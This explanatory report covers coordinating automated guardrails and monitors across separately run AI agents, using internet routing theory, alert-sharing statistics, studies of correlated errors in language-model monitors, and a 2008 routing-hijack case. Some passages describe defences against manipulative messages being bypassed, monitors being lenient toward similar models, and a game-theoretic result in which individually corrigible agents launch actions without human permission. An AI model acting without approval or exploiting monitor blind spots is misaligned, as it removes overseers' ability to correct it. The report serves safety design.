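# Coordinating automated guardrails across separately run AI systems

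## Guardrails, operators and the boundary between them

Organisations increasingly hand work to AI agents, and some of those agents are starting to deal with someone else's agents. A purchasing agent may have to agree a price with a wholesaler's sales agent and then pay through a third company's automated service. Each organisation's safety checks cover only its own systems. Coordinating guardrails across separately run AI systems means getting these checks to share warnings, resolve contradictory decisions, and keep problems in one system from spreading to the next.

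An agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. The loop lets an agent change course when a step fails, but it also makes the agent's possible actions very hard to list in advance.

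A guardrail is an automated rule or check that blocks, limits or undoes what an AI system does, such as a spending cap, a filter that strips customers' names from outgoing messages, or a mechanism that rolls back a bad edit to a database. A monitor is the part of a guardrail that watches the system's behaviour and raises an alert, a machine-readable warning that something may be unsafe. Some monitors can also stop the action, while others only log the alert for a person to act on. The operator is the organisation that runs a system and sets its guardrails. The boundary is the point where one operator's ability to see and control what systems do ends and another's begins.

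A boundary can separate two agents inside one firm, because Reid and colleagues count a division or even a single team as a governing unit. Operators are more commonly surprised by a boundary with an outside system. For example, a retailer builds a help-desk agent for human customers and assumes that it controls every agent involved. Then a customer uses an AI browser to contact the help desk, and the retailer's agent is dealing with a system that the retailer never vetted and cannot inspect.

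Such dealings are still fairly rare. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for their mid-2026 snapshot, they found companies using agents mainly for internal work or for narrow customer-facing jobs. Walmart uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. Payments have moved faster. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent made it.

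### Where a guardrail can sit

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) sorts guardrails by location. One location is the model itself, which a developer can train to make some behaviour less likely, though training cannot guarantee that the behaviour will not occur. Filters that a developer trains to catch bad inputs have a similar weakness. Nasr and colleagues, cited in the paper, got past 12 recent defences against manipulative messages, most of them more than 90% of the time.

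A guardrail can also sit around one agent, as a prompt, a monitor, a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) or a policy that software enforces while the agent runs. The tool safeagents, for example, sits between an agent and its model, checks each action before the agent's software carries it out, blocks those it classes as unsafe, and logs the blocked actions in a local file. This protects the agent's owner but does little for anyone else, because the owner can switch the tool off and outsiders have no access to the log.

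The last place for a guardrail is the interaction point, where one agent's action takes effect on another. For example, a marketplace can refuse a bid above the buyer's registered limit. One company can host the check for everyone, as the marketplace does, or each party can keep a copy of a shared log and check every entry itself. Each action in the log carries a cryptographic signature that anyone can verify.

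The case for rules at the interaction point holds even if every operator's own guardrails work well. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can each do exactly what their owner wants, but the buyer and seller still want different prices, and neither operator has any reason to rely on the other's checks. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that rules between separate owners should apply where the agents' actions take effect. They disclose a stake in this conclusion, since they designed the shared-record system that they tested in a simulated town. They also concede that a rule at the interaction point can refuse an action but cannot detect whether a permitted message misleads the agent that reads it. Training and monitoring are still necessary for that.

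### What an operator loses on the way out

How much an operator can do about any of this depends on what it has agreed with the others beforehand. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into tiers according to the least governance that any two of their agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims pipeline. Under federated governance, several operators share an environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and any common standards are voluntary.

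| Tier | Sight of the other agent | Logs | Power to reverse an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The operator can inspect every agent's design, settings and behaviour | Scattered among the agents, but all in the operator's hands | The operator can undo internal steps on its own authority |
| Federated governance | The operator sees inside its own agents only, unless the rules oblige others to disclose more | Each operator holds its own part, and the parts join up only if participants build the means | The operator needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute process or a court |
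| Open environments | The operator may not know who owns the other agent, or whether it is an AI at all | Nobody has the standing to require a common log | No agreed dispute process exists, and there may be nobody to pursue |

When governance moves from singular to federated, an operator loses most of its direct powers, though a good agreement can restore some of them. In open environments, there is no such agreement. Of the three lost powers, the power to reverse is probably the hardest to replace. An agent can commit its operator to a deal in seconds, and the seller may then ship goods or book subcontractors in response, but disputes move only as fast as people and courts can handle them.

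Operators in a federation can still compete, just as sellers on one marketplace accept the same terms and undercut each other. An operator enters a tier by choosing where to deploy, regardless of its agents' technical ability.

### One purchase, three monitors

A hypothetical purchase shows what coordination involves. A chain of dental clinics lets an agent buy supplies without human approval if the order is under $10,000. On an online marketplace, the agent agrees with a wholesaler's agent to buy 1,200 boxes of gloves for $9,600, then instructs a payment provider to pay. All three companies have monitors. The clinics' monitor checks the order against the spending limit and a list of approved suppliers, and passes it. The wholesaler's monitor checks that the price covers costs, and also passes it. The payment provider's monitor raises an alert because a large sum is going to an account opened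 six days ago, a pattern common in fraud, but the account is new because the wholesaler has just changed banks.

The alert goes into the provider's own queue. If it had reached the wholesaler, someone there could have confirmed the new account in a minute. Sharing alerts takes more than connecting two monitors. The wholesaler's system has to interpret the message correctly, and the provider has to decide how far to trust the reply, because a thief who had broken into the wholesaler's systems would confirm the account just as quickly. The provider may also owe the clinics confidentiality, which would limit what it can tell the wholesaler about them.

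The provider's guardrail holds the payment for 24 hours, although the clinics' guardrail has already approved it, and the wholesaler's guardrail cancels any order still unpaid after one hour. Each rule is sensible alone, but together they create a policy conflict, in which separate operators' guardrails give incompatible verdicts on the same action. Resolving the conflict means deciding whose verdict prevails, preferably before the one-hour limit starts running. Letting the strictest rule prevail would cancel a legitimate order in this case, so it is not always the safe choice. On a marketplace with agreed rules, a hold could pause the wholesaler's one-hour limit, but in an open environment nobody has the authority to set that rule.

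When the hour passes, the wholesaler's guardrail cancels the order and marks the clinics as a bad payer. Other sellers' guardrails pick up the mark and turn the clinics away. Gloves are running low, so the clinics' agent orders from five suppliers elsewhere at once. The payment provider's monitor detects a burst of unusual payments from a customer already under suspicion, and its guardrail freezes the account, which also blocks Friday's wages. This is a cascade, in which a failure, or a protective reaction to one, triggers further failures in other operators' systems. There was no attacker, and every guardrail worked as its operator intended. Operators can contain a cascade by limiting what one reaction can set off. For instance, a seller could require a second piece of evidence before refusing a customer because of someone else's mark.

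These tasks conflict. Sharing alerts faster would have saved the original order, but the bad-payer mark was also a shared alert, and it caused most of the damage.

### Evidence from networks and security teams

Agents have dealt with one another across boundaries for only a short time, and Reid and colleagues note that data on their failures are scarce, partly because public databases capture harms only once they are public. Internet network operators and security teams have worked on similar problems for decades. Routing is especially well documented. RouteViews, a project based at the University of Oregon, has collected routing data continuously since 1997.

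The internet consists of separately run networks, about 77,900 of them in January 2026 by the count in Huston (2026), *BGP in 2025*. Engineers call each one an autonomous system. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) gives the classic definition of an autonomous system as a set of routers under a single technical administration. The networks find paths to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network tells its direct neighbours that it can reach a block of internet addresses and lists the networks that traffic would cross on the way. A neighbour's router compares this announcement with the routes it has stored. If the new route is better, the router adopts it and may announce it onward, with its own network added to the list. When a route fails, the network withdraws it, and its neighbours switch to their next best route. Routes spread from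 neighbour to neighbour in this way, without an authoritative map of the whole internet.

Each network decides for itself which routes are better. Caesar and Rexford explain in *BGP routing policies in ISP networks* that an operator sets rules for which announcements to accept, which route to prefer and which neighbours to pass it on to. A provider will often prefer a route through a paying customer to a shorter one through a supplier that it has to pay. The weakness is that each network depends on what its neighbours announce. *Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) gives a working definition of a route leak as the spread of announcements beyond their intended scope. Most leaks come from accidental misconfiguration. BGP has no built-in way to slow a flood of updates, and Huston warns that if many networks adopted unstable settings,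 the protocol might well amplify the flood. Its protective response to errors is also blunt, since under the 2006 standard an error closes the connection between two routers and removes every route they had announced to each other.

Security teams exchange warnings about attacks. When defenders at one company find an intrusion, they can extract its traces, such as the attacker's internet address or a digital fingerprint of the malicious file, and send them in a standard format to other organisations, directly or through an industry group. The recipients' software then searches their systems for the same traces. Each recipient decides whether a match should block traffic automatically or only notify an analyst. The shared traces can expose information about the sender's affairs. Reid and colleagues describe one way to avoid this. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13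 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns while keeping customer data to themselves.

Both cases resemble the clinics' purchase in the respects that matter most for coordination. The owners are separate, the rules are local, everyone has a partial view, and software reacts before people can confer. They are still analogies, and they fit least well when it comes to messages. A BGP message has defined fields and, in the 2006 standard, a maximum length of 4,096 bytes, so a filter can test it piece by piece. Agents often exchange free text, in which a harmful request can be expressed in any number of ways. Fixed message formats are only a partial remedy, because a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can carry different meanings on the two sides of a boundary.

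Agents are also less predictable than routers. A router with the same routes and settings will generally make the same choice, because it works down an ordered list of tie-breakers. An agent started twice from identical conditions may do two different things, and a small change of wording can alter the result. This is a difference of degree, since Caesar and Rexford describe BGP's own mechanisms as overlapping and conflicting in unpredictable ways. But unpredictability in routing comes mostly from how the parts interact, while a single agent can be unpredictable on its own.

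Rivalry only partly sets the operators of AI systems apart. *Proactive Techniques for Correct and Predictable Internet Routing* (Feamster, 2005) described the internet as thousands of "autonomous, competing networks". But competing networks usually both want the traffic to arrive, and security teams at competing firms face the same attackers. The operators of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent both want a deal, but one wants a lower price and the other a higher one, so either may profit from what the other's monitor misses or from a false alert.

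Routers, unlike agents, use fixed messages and make fairly predictable choices. A safeguard that fails among routers will therefore probably do no better among agents, but one that succeeds may do so because of those conditions.

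## Theory: when separate rules conflict and what pooled alerts are worth

Routing is a good place to start on policy conflict because its rules are simple enough to prove things about. Every network ranks routes by its own preferences, and in the 1990s computer scientists began asking whether reasonable local rankings could keep the whole system from ever settling. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong reduced this question to an abstract problem in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (2002).

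The puzzle has a map of networks, with network 0 as the destination for all the others. Every other network has a list of acceptable paths to 0, ranked from best to worst. A network can use a path only while the next network along is using the rest of it. For instance, network 1 can send traffic along 1-3-0 only while network 3 sends its own traffic straight to 0. An assignment π gives each network u one path, π(u), or none. The choices open to u are the acceptable paths that take one step to a neighbour v and then follow π(v). The assignment is stable if every network has the highest-ranked of its choices. No network can then switch to a path it ranks higher while its neighbours' paths stay the same, though traffic may still take long or expensive routes.

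### A ring that never settles

Some of these puzzles have no stable assignment. Griffin and colleagues' example, BAD GADGET, has four networks around the destination. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) gives a smaller example with three. Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to the destination, 0. Each accepts only two paths, the direct one and one through a neighbour, and prefers the one through the neighbour. Network 1 prefers to go through 3, network 3 through 2, and network 2 through 1. The table shows what happens as they update one at a time.

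| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All start on direct routes | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 | Network 1 switches to its favourite | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 2 | Network 3 switches to its favourite, which breaks network 1's route | 1-3-0 (broken) | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 3 | Network 1 falls back | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-2-0 |
| 4 | Network 2 switches to its favourite, which breaks network 3's route | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-2-0 (broken) |
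| 5 | Network 3 falls back | 1-0 | 2-1-0 | 3-0 |
| 6 | Network 1 switches again, which breaks network 2's route | 1-3-0 | 2-1-0 (broken) | 3-0 |
| 7 | Network 2 falls back | 1-3-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |

Step 7 restores the position after step 1, and the cycle repeats. A different order of updates would not help, because no assignment of routes is stable. A network stays on its direct route only if its preferred neighbour is taking a detour, so direct routes and detours would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with three networks. If network 1 goes direct, network 2 goes through it. Network 3 then cannot use network 2 and has to go direct, so network 1 switches to going through network 3.

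Guardrails can fall into the same pattern. Suppose a retailer, a courier and a warehouse company all take instructions from a customs broker's agent, and each has a guardrail that can vet the agent first. Vetting costs money, so each company's rule is to accept its chosen partner's clearance only if that partner vetted the agent itself, and otherwise to do its own vetting. The retailer relies on the courier, the courier on the warehouse company, and the warehouse company on the retailer.

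Vetting the agent corresponds to the direct route and relying on a partner to the detour, so the same proof shows that no stable division of the work exists. The three guardrails will keep turning their vetting on and off as long as the rules stand. The result is worse if all three are vetting and update at the same moment, because each detects that its partner is vetting and stops, leaving the broker's agent unchecked until the next update. Each rule is reasonable on its own, and refusing second-hand clearances is even prudent.

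With three companies, someone could spot the problem on paper. For larger groups, Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a stable assignment exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The check also requires everyone's full rules, which operators may not want to reveal, and its result can go out of date. Griffin and colleagues constructed a network that has one stable assignment until a single link fails and none afterwards. A set of guardrails that works today might likewise stop settling when one operator goes offline.

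Slowing the reactions down doesn't remove the conflict either. Route flap damping temporarily ignores routes that change too often. According to Griffin and colleagues, this only makes such oscillations run in "slow motion", and it gives engineers too little information to find the cause.

### Settling without a coordinator

Griffin and colleagues traced the trouble to a structure they call a dispute wheel, which is a circle of networks. Each network has its own path to the destination but gives an equal or higher rank to a path that runs to the next network in the circle and then follows that network's own path. They proved that a system with no dispute wheel has exactly one stable assignment, always reaches it, and still settles after links fail. Some systems with a dispute wheel also settle, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

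Looking for dispute wheels still means seeing everyone's rankings. Gao and Rexford avoided this by using the commercial relationships between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers for free. Gao and Rexford set three conditions:

- **Preference.** A network ranks any route through a customer above any route through a peer or provider. Within each of these classes it can rank routes as it likes.
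- **Export.** A network tells its providers and peers only about its own addresses and its customers' routes. It tells its customers about everything.
- **Hierarchy.** No network is, directly or through a chain of others, its own provider.

The proof works through the hierarchy twice. In the first pass, from customers up to providers, each network picks its best customer route. That choice depends only on networks below it, which have already settled, and the preference condition ensures that no later offer from a peer or provider can displace it. In the second pass, from providers down to customers, each network without a customer route chooses among the routes its peers and providers offer. Its peers can offer only customer routes, which the first pass has fixed, and its providers have already settled. Real updates don't follow this order, but Gao and Rexford show that the system reaches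 the same end state from any starting point, provided that every network keeps updating. The proof still holds if links or networks are removed.

In their version of the three-network ring, network 3 has network 2 as a provider and network 0 as a customer, so it breaks the preference condition by favouring the route through network 2. If network 3 alone changed its ranking, it would stay on its direct route. Network 1 would then go through network 3, network 2 would go direct, and the ring would be stable.

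The conditions assume that networks form a hierarchy and that they comply. Networks have a financial reason to comply, because they do not have to pay their customers to carry traffic. Even so, *Policy-rich interdomain routing with local coordination*, by Shao and Gao, cites a survey in which 32% of networks did not follow the conditions completely. Of 97 networks, 16 preferred some peer or provider routes to customer routes, and 21 passed on peer or provider routes that the export condition would have blocked. The hierarchy has also flattened, as peer links grew from 14% of known links between networks in 1998 to 59% in 2018. Shao and Gao propose looser conditions that neighbouring networks can verify among themselves, so a little local coordination can give them some freedom in their rules.

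Operators of AI agents could borrow the method by agreeing on an order of responsibility. In the customs example, the ring disappears if the courier always vets the broker's agent and the other two may rely on that check. Agreeing on an order will probably be harder than in routing, because a company may buy from another company's agent and sell to it on the same day, so neither ranks above the other, and nobody pays the company that does the vetting. A marketplace could still require companies to accept an order before they join.

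### The danger of two acceptable outcomes

Rules that allow several workable arrangements can still keep systems from settling on one. Griffin and colleagues give the simplest case, in which networks 1 and 2 can each reach the destination directly but each prefers to go through the other. There are two stable assignments, since either network can go direct while the other goes through it. If one network moves first, the system settles at once. But if both move together, both switch to the detour, which then doesn't work, so both return to their direct routes and start again.

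Sami, Schapira and Zohar proved in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing* that any routing system with two stable outcomes can oscillate forever, even if every network keeps updating and hearing from its neighbours. Their proof colours each possible state of the system red if it can lead only to one stable outcome, blue if it can lead only to another, and purple if the result is still open. The starting state is purple, and from any purple state the system can go through every possible update and message and end in a purple state again. Since there are finitely many states, the system can eventually return to one it has visited before and repeat the same sequence forever.

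The theorem proves that oscillation is possible but doesn't give its probability. Persistent oscillation requires unfortunate timing, and irregular delays may well break the pattern in practice. A single stable outcome is not enough for safety. In *Policy Disputes in Path-Vector Protocols*, Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong mapped the 81 possible states of a network with only one stable outcome and found a group of states among which it could cycle indefinitely.

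The practical lesson for operators is to say who yields. Agreeing that "one of us will vet the agent" leaves two acceptable outcomes, while naming the courier leaves only one. Hierarchy also helps systems settle faster. Sami and colleagues measure time in phases. In each phase, every network hears from all its neighbours and updates at least once. Under the Gao-Rexford conditions, a system settles within 2α + 2 phases, where α is the length of the longest chain of customers and providers. They estimate that α is about five for the internet, which gives a limit of 12 phases however many networks take part.

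### Combining verdicts on one action

Guardrails can also conflict over a single action. Access control, the part of computer security that decides who may do what, has standard rules for combining conflicting verdicts, and the policy language XACML names them. Deny-overrides blocks the action if any rule refuses it, permit-overrides allows it if any rule approves it, and first-applicable uses the verdict of the first rule in an ordered list that covers the case.

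In the dental clinics' glove purchase, deny-overrides stops the payment if the provider's hold counts as a refusal. Permit-overrides releases the money because the clinics approved it, and would do so even if the new bank account belonged to a thief. First-applicable gives either result, depending on whose rule is listed first.

The drawback of each rule grows with the number of operators. Suppose ten operators screen every action, each refuses 1% of harmless actions and passes 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. Deny-overrides then blocks 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of harmless actions, while a harmful action gets past all ten guardrails only once in ten billion attempts. Permit-overrides almost never blocks a harmless action, but it passes 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of harmful ones, because an attacker needs only one guardrail to fail. The one-in-ten-billion figure should not be trusted,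 because the true rate would be much higher if the guardrails tend to miss the same attacks.

When guardrails belong to different operators, the rule for combining their verdicts also determines how much power each operator has. Deny-overrides gives every operator a veto, which a competitor could use to hold up a rival's deals. It also needs a policy for missing verdicts, since counting them as refusals lets one operator's outage stop everyone, while counting them as approvals gives attackers a reason to cause outages. Permit-overrides leaves everyone as exposed as the most lenient operator. First-applicable is quick and predictable, but it leaves operators to argue over the order of the rules, and without a shared list each will naturally put its own first.

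Under deny-overrides and permit-overrides, the order in which verdicts arrive makes no difference, and the combined decision cannot oscillate as long as each guardrail judges the action on its own evidence. Problems return when guardrails treat each other's verdicts as evidence, as the sellers did when they turned the clinics away because of the wholesaler's bad-payer mark. If every seller refuses any buyer that another seller refuses, the outcome is stable only when all of them accept the clinics or all refuse them. One mistaken mark can move the whole group from accepting the clinics to refusing them, and the group cannot then return to accepting them, because each refusal justifies the others.

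### Agents that would each have waited alone

Guardrails that end with a person who can approve or stop an action depend on corrigibility, which means that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are corrigible individually can fail to be corrigible as a group.

Their model extends an earlier game with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It is unsure whether the action would help or harm, while the human knows but sometimes chooses badly. Waiting gives the human a chance to stop a harmful action, at the risk that the human will stop a good one. The agent counts as corrigible if its expected payoff from waiting is at least as high as from either alternative. If its estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution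 with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is, the agent is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. The agent therefore acts or switches off without asking when it is confident enough about the action's value or the human is erratic enough.

Agrawal and colleagues then work through an example with two agents, each controlling one advertising campaign for the same firm under a single marketing manager. Each agent values its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48. Both σ and β equal 1, so the threshold is 0.5 and each agent is narrowly corrigible. When the other agent is switched off, waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48.

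If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint payoff is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Waiting carries a new risk, because the manager might run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. If the second agent acts, the first expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from acting, so it acts. If the first agent acts, the second expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts. The only pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither agent would gain by changing alone, is for both to launch without permission. Yet by their own estimates, both would do better if both waited, with expected payoffs of 0.39 for the first and 0.40 for the second.

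The failure depends on how the two actions interact. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs, any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together. This result can fail if the joint payoff differs even slightly from that sum. For example, an agent with a mean estimate of 0.4 is corrigible alone, but a constant bonus of 0.15 when both agents act raises its effective estimate to 0.55, which is over the threshold.

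Several assumptions limit how far this applies to separate operators. The agents answer to one human, share one true payoff, move simultaneously and cannot communicate. Agrawal and colleagues expect that several overseers would make matters worse, but they leave that case to future work. An earlier version of the paper comes closer to it with an example of two nations' cyber-defence systems. If both systems wait for their governments, each side gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so a credible agreement to wait could be enough to reach the better one. The payoffs are illustrative rather than measured.

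The model also lets an agent override the human's off switch. The agent's incentive to act early matters much less when a marketplace or payment system refuses to carry out unapproved actions, so the result strengthens the case for enforcing approval at the interaction point.

### What a second alert adds

How much operators should trust an alert depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are correct, so a flagged action has about an 8% chance of being harmful. Harmless actions are so common that even a 1% error rate produces about eleven false alarms for every correct alert.

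Now suppose a second operator's monitor, with the same accuracy, independently examines the same actions. It flags 81 of the 90 harmful actions the first monitor caught, but only about 10 of the first monitor's 999 false alarms. When both monitors flag an action, the chance that it is harmful is 81 out of 91, or 89%. The best argument for sharing alerts is that two weak signals can be combined into a strong one in this way.

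Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in a form that is easier to extend. It multiplies the odds of harm by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the action is harmful divided by its probability if the action is harmless. Here the ratio is 0.90/0.01, or 90. The odds start at 1 to 999. One alert raises them to 90 to 999, a probability of 8%, and a second independent alert raises them to 8,100 to 999, a probability of 89%.

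But the second message may be a copy of the first, forwarded by a partner. The partner would have forwarded the alert whether it was right or wrong, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the chance of harm stays at 8%. A recipient that mistakes the copy for a second observation will estimate the chance at 89%. If it blocks the action on that basis, it will be wrong about eleven times out of twelve. If the copy then returns to the first operator, which counts it as outside confirmation, and circulates once more, three apparent alerts produce an estimate of 99.9% from a single observation.

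To choose between 8% and 89%, the recipient has to know whether the messages come from the same observation. The text may not show this, because two honest observers of one event could send almost identical alerts. Every alert must therefore carry its origin, at a minimum as an identifier that the first monitor assigns and every relay preserves. The identifier can be a random number, so an operator can show that an alert is a copy without revealing whose customer it concerns. A list of relays would also expose loops. Griffin and colleagues describe a similar extension for routing, in which each path carries its history and a policy conflict appears as a cycle in that history.

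Even separate observations may share a source. If two monitors use the same blocklist, one bad entry triggers both. The same problem arises when one threat feed copies entries from another. An alert should therefore identify both the monitor that raised it and the evidence behind it.

### Monitors that are wrong together

Two monitors can examine an action separately, with different evidence, and still make the same mistake because they reason alike. This is a realistic risk for monitors that read free text, since they will often be language models. Several studies have measured how much different models' errors overlap, but none tested safety monitors in use, so their results are only indirect evidence.

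In the broadest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. This happened 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random, and 42% of the time on HuggingFace, compared with 13% at random.

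Buying from different suppliers removes only some of this overlap. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the HuggingFace data, two models of average accuracy from different companies, with different architectures, still gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions that both missed. Sharing a company added roughly 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture roughly 8. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Having different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that monitors are independent.

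More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

For monitors, though, whether they err on the same cases matters more than whether they agree on a wrong option. A monitor usually has only two answers, alert or no alert, so two monitors that err on the same case give the same wrong answer.

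Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets and used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

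n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is their average correlation. With nine judges and φ at 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine judges were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge, at 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Established methods for weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

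Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed. If 55 people choose one answer and 45 another, nine models that give the second answer all count as wrong. In Kohli's default analysis, differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the main shortfall, but a monitor looking for stolen credentials might face clearer cases.

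Suppose the two monitors in the earlier example are each as accurate as before, but their errors have a correlation of 0.39 among both harmful and harmless actions. Out of 100,000 actions, both monitors flag about 85 harmful ones and about 397 harmless ones. The chance of harm after two alerts is then about 18%, compared with 89% for independent monitors. The share of harmful actions that both miss also rises from 1% to 4.5%. The correlation comes from a different task, so the 18% only illustrates how much the value of a second alert depends on independence.

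A monitor can also resemble the agent it watches. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 others on 8,707 questions without an answer key. Their similarity score corrects for the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for each model's confidence. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This is partly because better models deserve better marks, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after they controlled for accuracy.

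One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71% of the time and those of a more accurate model from Meta's Llama family as right 67% of the time. A monitor may therefore be most lenient towards an agent built on a similar model, and an operator often won't know which model a counterparty's agent uses. Goel and colleagues also found, as Kim and colleagues did, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so better monitors will not necessarily be more independent.

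Shared errors can also shut someone out everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable, so error doesn't explain the whole gap. But if one operator's monitor wrongly flags a customer, other operators' monitors may well do the same, even if no operator has shared an alert.

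*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from a different family. The evidence supports this as a sensible minimum but suggests that the gain may be modest. Giving the monitor different evidence would probably help more. In the glove purchase, a second language model looking at the same six-day-old account might well have raised the same false alarm. The wholesaler's record of its change of bank, confirmed through a contact the payment provider already had on file, would have settled the matter.

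## Case reports: routing failures that crossed networks

The proofs about stable routing assume that each network announces what its operators intend and that messages arrive intact. Real failures often begin when one of these assumptions is false. In four well-documented cases between 2008 and 2026, a problem that started at one organisation caused damage through equipment belonging to others.

### Pakistan Telecom, February 2008

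The government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), Pakistan Telecom set up its own machines under YouTube's three addresses so that its users' requests would go to them. The obvious method, a filter that discards traffic to the site's addresses, affects only the network that runs it.

This method depended on a route, which could spread to other networks. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom announced to its provider, PCCW Global, that it could reach a block of 256 addresses that included YouTube's three. PCCW passed the announcement on. YouTube was announcing the same addresses as part of a larger block of 1,024, but when two routes cover an address, routers follow the one for the smaller block. Almost every network that received Pakistan Telecom's route therefore used it.

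RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by Europe's internet address registry, found that the false route reached its widest extent within about two minutes. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, which an engineer at the monitoring firm Renesys wrote that evening, counted 97 networks carrying the route and estimated that it reached a little over two-thirds of the internet.

YouTube's staff responded after 80 minutes by announcing the 256-address block themselves, and about 40 providers dropped the false route within a minute or so. Eleven minutes later, YouTube announced the two halves of the block separately. These smaller blocks took precedence over the false route wherever they arrived, but they didn't reach every network. In a later snapshot, RIPE NCC found one of the half-blocks at only 21 of its observation points, compared with 105 for the full block, probably because many networks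 refuse routes to blocks that small.

Strict filters, which are meant to block false routes, may have slowed the first correction too. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, reported that none of YouTube's own providers seemed to have accepted the correction, and blamed their restrictive filters. McPherson (2008), replying under the same title, thought the routers' ordinary preference for shorter paths was a sufficient explanation.

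PCCW could stop the spread at its source. At 21:01, after two hours and 14 minutes, it withdrew every route that originated with Pakistan Telecom, but it kept carrying routes from other Pakistani networks that connected through Pakistan Telecom. One operator in the mailing-list thread *YouTube IP Hijacking* (2008) had proposed that everyone reject any route with Pakistan Telecom anywhere in its path, which could have cut off those other networks too.

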